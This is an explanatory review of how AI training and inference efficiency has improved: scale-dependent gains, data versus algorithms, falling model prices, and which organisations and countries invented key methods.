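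The paper may also understate scale dependence by treating mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found the gain to be larger and to grow with compute. One estimated 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Researchers therefore have good reason to think that some important gains grow with scale, but only a rough idea of how large they become.

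### Measured progress without new methods

If a gain grows with compute, a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress just by buying more chips. For example, a lab could adopt the Transformer with a starting advantage of 100× over an LSTM, then change only its training compute. If that compute grows 4.2× a year, the advantage grows by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation.

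| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the lab's first Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 1× |
| 1 | 4.2 | 163× | 1× |
| 2 | 18 | 266× | 1× |
| 3 | 74 | 433× | 1× |

The lab's efficiency improved by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to the lab's own first Transformer. With the LSTM as the baseline, the formula in the previous section credits efficiency with a quarter of the lab's progress. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows that the lab's researchers discovered no efficiency gains during those three years.

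A statistical estimate could avoid the confusion if it included enough models from different years trained with the same compute. In the lab's case, later models would do no better than earlier ones of the same size, so the estimate would show no progress. But compute and release date are closely correlated in the existing data, so the 8-month halving time could reflect a large delayed benefit from the Transformer.

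Even with perfect data, some of the credit would have no clear owner. Take a lab that moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations to a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, and suppose the Transformer is worth 6.3× at the smaller scale and 26× at the larger. Matching the final model with an LSTM would take 780 times the original compute. How much of that came from the Transformer depends on which change the analyst counts first:

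| Order of counting | Credit to compute | Credit to the Transformer | Transformer's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30× | 26× | 49% |
| Transformer first | 124× | 6.3× | 28% |

Extra compute alone gives 30× and the Transformer alone gives 6.3×, which multiply to 189×. The remaining factor of about 4 comes from combining the two. Shapley values would divide it evenly between them, but that is an accounting convention, because the lab would have lost the whole factor if it had skipped either change.

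Published methods help developers much more if they have enough compute to use them at scale. According to Forethought, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply an efficiency gain of 21,400× at the 2025 frontier, but only 155× for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ operations.

### The case for better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter them heavily and add synthetic text, written by AI models, that covers the skills they want. Millidge expects a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even with enough of that data. No company has released such a model, so people can easily mistake the effect of data for the effect of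 scale.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Millidge says Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, almost entirely because its data are more plentiful and better matched to the tasks that people measure. Microsoft's small Phi models, which improved greatly at a fixed size, support the same conclusion. So does spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs as far as Millidge could tell. Millidge calls the argument "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3 was also trained on more data, and therefore with more compute, so comparing it with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

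Millidge proposed settling the matter by training old and new model designs on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a version of this experiment in September 2026. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with every combination. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. In models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain, based on average scores across ten fairly easy benchmarks. Measured in doublings, data supplied about two-thirds of the improvement.

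This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from very small models. The researchers suspect that filtering matters less at larger scale, because a big model has room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering stops helping with enough compute. Some recipe changes may matter more at scale, since they keep large training runs stable or make them possible. The gains from recipe and data also overlapped. Changing both improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give.

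Millidge's and Gundlach's arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different measurements. The 22,000× figure is based on how well models predict a few standard collections of text. Training on mathematics problems and clean educational pages does little to improve those predictions, but it can greatly raise scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. Better data can therefore explain much of the recent benchmark progress without explaining much of the 22,000×. Ho thinks both data and scale dependence are important, and doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before the survey without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

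### Hardware tuning and the falling cost of GPT-2

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a broader breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, wrote the essay quickly and asked for corrections. It sorts improvements into five groups:

| Group | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better rules for adjusting parameters | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla |
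| Handling longer texts | Ways to use less memory per token | Important, but not quantified |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code for the same calculation | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, but with a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filtering | Large for benchmarks, but not quantified |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, RLVR, images | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

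A gain of 10× since 2018 is only about 30% a year, far below the 4× a year that Amodei guessed. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes a lot of hardware tuning and that some of this is counted twice. Suppose a company's chips use 60% of their theoretical capacity for useful arithmetic. The company triples its number of chips, but utilisation falls to 40% because the larger network is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. This makes training 1.5× more efficient, and the company might call it algorithmic progress. But the company is doing only 3× as much useful arithmetic as before it added the chips, in line with the number of chips. Multiplying this 3× by the engineers' 1.5× gives 4.5×, which wrongly counts the recovered utilisation as an extra gain.

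Figures one reader posted under the essay support the idea that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady. Utilisation was 30% in a 2019 Nvidia system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. It is less clear whether Amodei double-counts. He didn't say which improvements the 4× includes, and he offered it as a rate for 2025, while Byrnes tests it by assuming similar progress over seven years. The double-counting charge also doesn't apply to estimates, such as Epoch AI's, that count the operations a training run actually performed, because better utilisation doesn't change that number.

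As a check, Byrnes considers what it costs to match GPT-2. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later published nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the fall might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the doublings |
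|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Hardware tuning | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to be plausible and did not measure them separately. They show that cost can fall 600-fold without a 600-fold improvement in algorithms, but not what share of the fall came from data or any other factor.

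*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) tests parts of this account with records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024 to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The training text and the eight Nvidia chips stay the same, so better data and newer hardware cannot explain the gains. Entrants cut the training compute by a factor of roughly 30. The improvements that sped up training without reducing the number of operations added a combined speedup of only about 1.1×. However, Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operation counts. The contest also started from code that already ran efficiently, so hardware tuning may have mattered more in earlier years.

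To cover those years, Gundlach looks at Karpathy's earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. Computing had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the replication used about a third as many operations as the original. Better use of the hardware accounts for the remaining factor of a little over 2, close to Byrnes's 2.5×, though Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. Gundlach's 10× for cheaper hardware is higher than Byrnes's 6×. If it is right, the other three factors account for only 60× of the 600-fold fall, instead of 100×.

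The contest's 30× gain fits less well with Byrnes's estimate of 5× for learning algorithms. Some of the difference probably comes from tricks that work only for this contest or at this model size. Gundlach also suspects that the ablations missed some real innovations, because they predict a gain of 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, while the contest's pace implies 6.8×. Gundlach gets that pace, about 1.6× a year, by spreading the gains over the seven years since GPT-2, on the view that the contest retraces progress over that period. The entrants made the gains in about two years, so the yearly rate depends heavily on which period is used.

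Gundlach takes a position on data between those of Byrnes and Millidge. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by repeating a small dataset, probably ten times or more. In newer runs, developers use a much larger dataset once and choose its size better. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality text alone gave a gain of 2× to 4×, while quality and better use of data together gave around 10×. Much of the apparent progress in data may therefore come from knowing better how much text to use and how often to repeat it. Gundlach finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

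### The gain from reasoning models

None of these breakdowns estimates the gain from training models to reason, which began to produce gains after the period that Ho's and Gundlach's teams studied. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect as o1's reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. The ratio was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions.

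Other benchmarks and model pairs gave values from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. They judged the gain plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is true if the Transformer's gain was about 7×, but not if it was in the hundreds, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate.

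Only part of the 10× is a training gain in the usual sense, because reasoning models also write much more before they answer. Users can switch extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which helps to separate the two effects. With thinking off, it had about half the total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured in doublings. If the total is 10×, training and longer thinking contribute about 3× each. Thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, emphasises that users pay for this extra computing with every answer. He has mainly treated reinforcement learning as a way to let models make good use of it.

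The estimate has other weaknesses. Ho and Berg had few models to work with and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially its predecessor with reasoning training added. They also ignored other improvements in pre-training, which could make the estimate too low. The benefit also varies by task. Reasoning models did much better on competition mathematics but hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

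Reasoning training is also hard to assign to algorithms, data or scale. It needs many tasks with checkable answers, which are a kind of data. It also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because one that never succeeds earns no rewards to learn from. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because earlier improvements in data had made models good enough. Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving much sooner under this training, which suggests that the gain grows with scale. But as of August 2026, Forethought knew of no study that measured how the gain changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

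## Why has the price of using AI fallen so fast?

The price customers pay to run a model has fallen about as dramatically as the compute needed to train one. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a reasoning model from OpenAI's o3 series cost about $0.30 a question to score 75%. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts that drop at roughly 725-fold, which is more than 80× a year and far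 faster than the typical 13×.

Prices can fall because models need less computing to do the same work, because chips get cheaper, or because companies accept smaller profits. Only the first is an inference efficiency gain.

### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of pages by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. For each model, they used the cheapest provider's price. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model read and wrote during a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of the whole test. For GPQA Diamond, this produced 138 prices for 93 models.

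The team then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

ln(benchmark price) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × t

Here t is time in years and c is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. The main analysis leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, because a customer who cared only about price and score would have no reason to choose it.

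| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | too few models | too few models |

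The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Prices fell much faster for strong performance than for weak. They fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 a year in the lowest.

An older estimate from Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance. It used the price per token, so it did not account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figures, along with a later starting date and many more models per benchmark.

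### Splitting the fall into hardware, margins and efficiency

Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the price trend for open-weight models as a better measure of technical progress. They attribute the faster price drop among other models to shrinking profit margins. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 3× a year.

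Take a set of GPQA Diamond questions that costs $1.00 to answer. Hardware that is 30% cheaper brings the cost down to 70 cents. An efficiency gain of 3.2× brings it to about 22 cents. Prices for all models fell 5.3× while open-weight prices fell 4.6×, and the ratio of 1.15× goes to lower margins. The final price is about 19 cents. The same arithmetic for the mathematics benchmark gives a rather different split:

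| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Share of the fall | Mock AIME | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Lower margins | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Efficiency | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

The efficiency figures agree well, but the margin figures don't. Margins here are whatever remains after the other two steps, so they include any efficiency gains that closed labs made but open-weight developers did not. The intervals for the two groups of models also overlap so much that the data are only weak evidence of a difference between them. There is some separate evidence that competition lowered prices. *The Price of Progress* found a sudden price drop among closed models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, but not among open ones. An earlier post, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, also found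 that prices fell more slowly and evenly for open models, and suggested that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of later proprietary ones.

The hardware step needs a correction. The 30% comes from an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which lowers costs by 23%, not 30%. Using 23% would raise the efficiency gain on GPQA Diamond to 3.5×. Epoch AI's newer estimate, a 49% improvement a year since 2023, would lower the gain to 3.1×, so neither figure changes the conclusion much.

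The choice of models affects the estimate far more. Across all open-weight models, including those that earlier models had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have delivered. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aim at other goals, such as speed or skills the benchmark doesn't cover. That is reasonable, but keeping only models that no earlier one had beaten also builds some improvement into the sample. The 3× figure therefore describes the best available deals, and an ordinary new model may offer a much smaller improvement.

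Tadepalli adds that the estimate is based on two benchmarks, a few open models and a short period. However, the result is close to the historical baseline of 2.7× a year for pre-training.

### How an answer gets cheaper

Since running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, the cost of an answer is roughly

cost ≈ tokens written × 2 × active parameters × cost per operation

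A company can lower any of these terms.

The most direct way to reduce the number of parameters is to train a smaller model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that distillation can help such a model match an earlier, larger one. A company that distils its own model can also use the reasoning and full output probabilities that it withholds from customers.

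Small models now cost much less than larger models from the same family. In September 2026, according to *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), Alibaba charged $0.47 per million output tokens for Qwen 3.8 Flash and $6 for Qwen 3.8 Max, while Google charged $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some small models also compete with recent flagships. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, but on finding information in long texts it scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

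Developers can also build a large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. A mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters might use 40 billion per token, which takes a tenth of the arithmetic of a *dense* model of the same size, which uses them all. It saves less memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixtures of experts offered the best prices at medium and high scores, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size. The mixtures were often newer, though, so better data or training may explain part of their advantage.

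Lower numerical precision makes a model cheaper to run. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits but can round it to 8 or 4, usually with a small loss of quality. To generate a token, the chips must fetch every active parameter from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so halving the bits can nearly double the speed. The gains run out quickly because a stored number needs at least one bit, as Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Commenters on that essay added that low precision helps most on chips designed for low-precision arithmetic, so part of the gain comes from hardware.

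Providers save even more by serving many requests at once. Suppose a model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the chips can read 10,000 gigabytes a second. The chips must read all the parameters to produce each token, which takes a hundredth of a second, so a single user gets 100 tokens a second. If the provider serves 50 users together, each reading produces a token for every user. The same chips then produce 5,000 tokens a second, and the cost per token falls almost 50-fold.

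This can't continue forever, because the arithmetic eventually takes longer than the reading, and the chips must also store intermediate results for every conversation. Engineers have found ways to compress these results or waste less memory on them, and DeepSeek's attention designs also reduce the memory they need. In another technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

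Larger groups also make each user wait longer. Artificial Analysis accounts for this with a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting speed targets. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run such agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work, though faster memory in newer chips may account for some of the gain.

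Serving requests together also gives popular companies a cost advantage that doesn't come from better methods. A provider with too few customers to fill its chips has higher costs per token than a busier competitor, even if both run the same model and software.

### Is in-house distillation the main cause?

Byrnes accepts the figure of 3× a year and proposes that distillation within companies explains most of it. As a company's largest model improves, the small models trained on its outputs also improve and reach scores that once required a much larger model.

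One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that a new technique should cause a single jump. Small models suddenly get better when developers first distil a large model, but after that, small and large models should improve together unless the method of distillation itself improves. For example, the gap between two generations of Google's small Gemini Flash models is presumably about the same as the gap between the same generations of the larger Gemini Pro.

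Byrnes replied with an example in which the model's size changes. Alice distils an older flagship model into a student with 100 billion parameters, while Bob distils a newer, better flagship into one with 40 billion. The two students score the same because Bob's has a better teacher, but Bob's needs 2.5 times less computing per token. The next flagship may allow an even smaller student. The commenter accepted that this could happen, but described it as largely progress in data.

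Byrnes's example shows how distillation, an old technique, can produce a steady fall in price. But the price keeps falling only as long as the teacher models improve, so the fall also depends on whatever makes the largest models better. The objection is right that distillation alone would soon stop producing gains.

Nobody has measured whether distillation explains *most* of the trend. That would require comparable small models trained without a teacher. Market prices can't isolate distillation's effect, because small models would also get cheaper for their quality if developers used better data or trained them for longer. The 3× figure can't isolate it either, because Gundlach and colleagues' definition of algorithmic progress includes distillation, better data and mixtures of experts.

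If Byrnes is right, the measured fall in price may overstate what customers gain. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, however good the model they learn from is.

### Do reasoning models change the result?

Reasoning models make the price per token a poor guide to the price of an answer. A model that charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many costs five times as much to use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on coding tasks and found large, consistent differences in how many tokens they used. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy. In the more expensive models, about half of the actions on files repeated earlier work on the same file.

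The error can also go the other way, because developers have taught newer models to reason more briefly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of roughly 5× a year. Epoch AI's overall estimate, which allows for longer answers, is 5× to 10× a year, the same as in *The Price of Progress*.

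The price of a fixed score has therefore kept falling despite reasoning models, but these models help explain why the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year, because leading models became larger and generated more text. On GPQA Diamond, yearly improvement in scores was about half as large when price was held constant. The difference was smaller for mathematics and software, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer much more expensive.

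### What newer prices show

Estimates for 2026 differ widely. Roodman's 13× a year is somewhat faster than the earlier estimates, but Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Using posted prices and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks, Zhu estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. It didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found moderate declines, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

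Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averages across all models on sale, giving a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. Among 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about 7× a year when all models counted equally and 21× when weighted by use. Zhu also measured prices per token, so missed savings from shorter answers. The available data on tokens per task covered too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman's result.

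Leaked benchmark questions may account for some of the rest. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test showed signs consistent with questions leaking into training data. Under one way of handling measurement error, removing those six cut the estimated fall from 53% a year to 30%. A model that has seen the questions can score higher without being more capable, so leaks could exaggerate any estimate of falling prices based on benchmarks.

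### Why a low price is weak evidence of efficiency

Suppose two companies each spend $2 on chips and electricity to produce a million tokens. One charges $8 to recover its research and training costs, while the other charges $1.50, taking a loss to win customers. The second company's price is less than a fifth of the first's, although the two are equally efficient. A third company might run someone else's open-weight model at the same $2 cost and charge $2.20, since it has no research to pay for.

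A trend over several years is better evidence than a single price, because if a company always charges four times its costs, its prices fall as fast as its costs. Changes in margins distort the trend, and restricting the sample to open-weight models only partly solves this. If hosts charged 1.5 times their costs at the start of a year and only broke even at the end, a measured efficiency gain of 3.2× would actually be 2.1×. Gundlach and colleagues discarded prices of zero as probable promotions, but a price slightly above zero can also be a promotion.

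Posted prices also differ from what customers pay. Zhu found one model with three prices at release, including a discounted launch rate from its developer, and had no public data on the discounts that large customers negotiate. Prices can also stay high while costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model whose price changed after release, although better software and newer chips would normally make an existing model cheaper to run. Most of the price drop Zhu measured came in the few months when new models went on sale, such as February 2025 (DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) and September 2025 (OpenAI's small GPT-5 models).

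## Who invented the methods that made training cheaper?

Nearly every current language model uses the Transformer, which Google researchers published openly in 2017. Most other widely used methods also have a first paper, so we can usually find out who wrote it and where they worked. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) each trace the methods used in a set of leading models to their origins. They cover most of the methods in the table below, which also includes three more recent ones: GRPO, reasoning training and Muon.

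| Method | What it does | First published | Authors' organisations | Measured training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts layer | Uses only part of the model for each token | January 2017 | Google (US), Jagiellonian University (Poland) | About 2×, possibly much more at scale |
| Transformer | Draws directly on any earlier token | June 2017 | Google (US), University of Toronto (Canada) | 352× at 2023 scale in one study, 7.2× in another |
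| AdamW | Rule for adjusting parameters | November 2017 | University of Freiburg (Germany) | 1.7× to 1.9× over plain gradient descent |
| Pre-normalization | Rescales signals before each layer's main computation | 2018 | Facebook, now Meta (US) | 1.87× |
| Scaling laws | Predict loss from model size, data and compute | January 2020 | OpenAI, Johns Hopkins University (US) | None available |
| SwiGLU | Function inside each layer | February 2020 | Google (US) | 1.17× |
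| Rotary position encoding | Marks each token's place in the text | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology (China) | 1.44× |
| Chinchilla scaling | Balances model size against training text | March 2022 | DeepMind (UK) | 3.7× at 2023 scale |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data in and out of memory | May 2022 | Stanford University, University at Buffalo (US) | Saves time, not operations |
| Grouped-query attention | Stores less for each earlier token | May 2023 | Google (US) | None available; makes models cheaper to run |
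| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one question | February 2024 | DeepSeek, Tsinghua University, Peking University (China) | None available |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what the model stores for each earlier token | May 2024 | DeepSeek (China) | None available; makes models cheaper to run |
| Reasoning training (o1) | Rewards correct answers after long written reasoning | September 2024 | OpenAI (US) | About 10× on some benchmarks |
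| Muon | Rule for adjusting parameters | December 2024 | Keller Jordan and online collaborators (US and elsewhere) | About 2× over AdamW |

Several of these origins are debatable. Four researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, long before anyone could train a large one. A Google team made the idea work in large language models in 2017. Jordan's group invented Muon through the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small model quickly, and had no formal paper on it at first. Moonshot, the Chinese company, adapted Muon for larger models in 2025 and supplied the 2× figure, along with much of the evidence that the method was worth using. Barnett notes that this kind of follow-up work can take far more compute than the original research.

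### Counting every method equally

Cottier and colleagues started with the methods described in a survey of large language models. They credited each method to the earliest paper they could find that introduced it, then checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models from before June 2023 used it. Three of the ten models were Chinese. Their list has 26 methods that at least one of the models used and whose credited paper had at least one author at a company.

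| Company | Methods | Share of the 26 | Times the ten models adopted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 54% | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19% | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 12% | 13 |

Chinese companies account for one method on the list (4% of the total), rotary position encoding. They account for two (8%) if Baidu shares the credit for mixed-precision training, which its researchers developed with the American chip company Nvidia. Baidu, Tencent and Huawei published many papers in those years, but their papers received far fewer citations per author than papers from Google or Microsoft.

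Google's lead is partly a result of how the list divides up methods. The Transformer paper appears three times, for the general design, its way of encoding positions, and its two-part form, in which one half processes the input and the other generates the output. Another Google paper appears twice. If each paper counts once, Google has 11 of 23, or 48%. OpenAI is second, but it would fall behind Meta if the list left out putting examples in a prompt, which some readers may not consider a method. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask for particular caution with this part of the study. They also left out methods that came only from universities, such as Adam, the predecessor of AdamW.

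Barnett's list is newer and includes universities. It covers 36 pre-training methods used in two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they were based on. American organisations developed 24 of the methods, including one jointly with Britain and one with France. Six came from China, three from Britain alone, and one each from Germany, Canada and Singapore. Universities developed seven of the 36.

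China's share of the methods is about 17%, at least twice what it was on the 2023 list. Only one of the 28 methods from before 2024 is Chinese, but five of the eight from 2024 are. All five came from DeepSeek and are on the list because DeepSeek used them in its own model. Barnett points out that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, so the Chinese share is probably too high.

Two of DeepSeek's five entries also build closely on American work. One is a test of a training method that OpenAI had published two years earlier, in which the model fills in missing text. The other is DeepSeek's version of predicting several tokens at once, a method Meta researchers had published that April. The list likewise gives Meta a separate entry for its adjustment to rotary encoding. Merging these three adaptations with the originals leaves 33 methods, 23 from the United States and four from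 China, and lowers China's share to 12%.

These two lists are the best available counts of inventions, but they don't show how well Chinese labs have done since 2024. A better test would be whether other developers adopted DeepSeek's methods, rather than whether DeepSeek used them itself. Cottier and colleagues measured adoption this way, but only for models up to mid-2023.

### Weighting each method by its gain

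Counting every method equally gives SwiGLU, which improved efficiency by 1.17×, as much credit as the Transformer. We can instead weight each method by its efficiency gain, measured in doublings. The later version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, reconstructs progress up to 2023 and makes this possible for a handful of methods. Its total gain of 3,360× divides roughly as follows.

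| Method | Gain | Share of the doublings | Inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352× | 72% | Google |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% | DeepMind |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | 9% | Google |
| Smaller changes, including pre-normalization, rotary encoding and SwiGLU | 1.3× | 3% | Meta, Zhuiyi, Google and others |

Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, receive about 97% of the credit. Rotary encoding, the only Chinese method in the calculation, accounts for about 1%. DeepSeek receives none because its methods came later.

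This result depends heavily on the Transformer's gain, which the team extrapolated from very small models. If the gain was only 7.2×, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the Transformer accounts for about a fifth of their 22,000× total on a log scale. Most of the credit would then go to many smaller improvements that nobody has measured individually. The Transformer's inventors would probably still deserve more credit than any other team.

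Weighting by gain can also assign credit oddly. DeepMind gets 16% of the credit because it corrected OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size, while OpenAI gets none for the scaling laws. Yet DeepMind's correction built on those laws, which also gave developers a reason to expect that larger training runs would be worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out training data because estimates of its effect are so uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a claimed 10× gain from DCLM, a public dataset that a mostly academic American team released in 2024, but notes that most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in the same team's tests. If the 10× figure is right, the DCLM team would get credit for about 22% of a total enlarged to include it, more than DeepMind gets for Chinchilla. OpenAI would get as much for the 10× gain from its reasoning training. But researchers measured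 the reasoning gain on benchmarks, while the gains in the table come from how well models predict text, so adding them gives only a rough idea.

Finally, weighting methods by the training operations they save gives no credit to those that save only time or memory. Thirteen of the 36 methods on Barnett's list, including FlashAttention, perform exactly the same calculation as before but use the hardware better. Most of these 13 spread a training run over thousands of chips, and developers could not have trained the largest models without something like them. Grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's latent attention also get little or no credit under this rule, because they mainly make a finished model cheaper to run.

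### Employers, workplaces and people

The country credited with a method also depends on the counting rule. Seven of the Transformer's eight authors worked at Google, and the paper lists the eighth, Aidan Gomez, under the University of Toronto. Barnett assigns the paper to the United States. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, which would give full credit to both the United States and Canada. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, uses a fractional rule that would give the United States seven-eighths of the credit and Canada one-eighth. None of these rules is based on where the authors came from, and six of the eight were born outside the United States.

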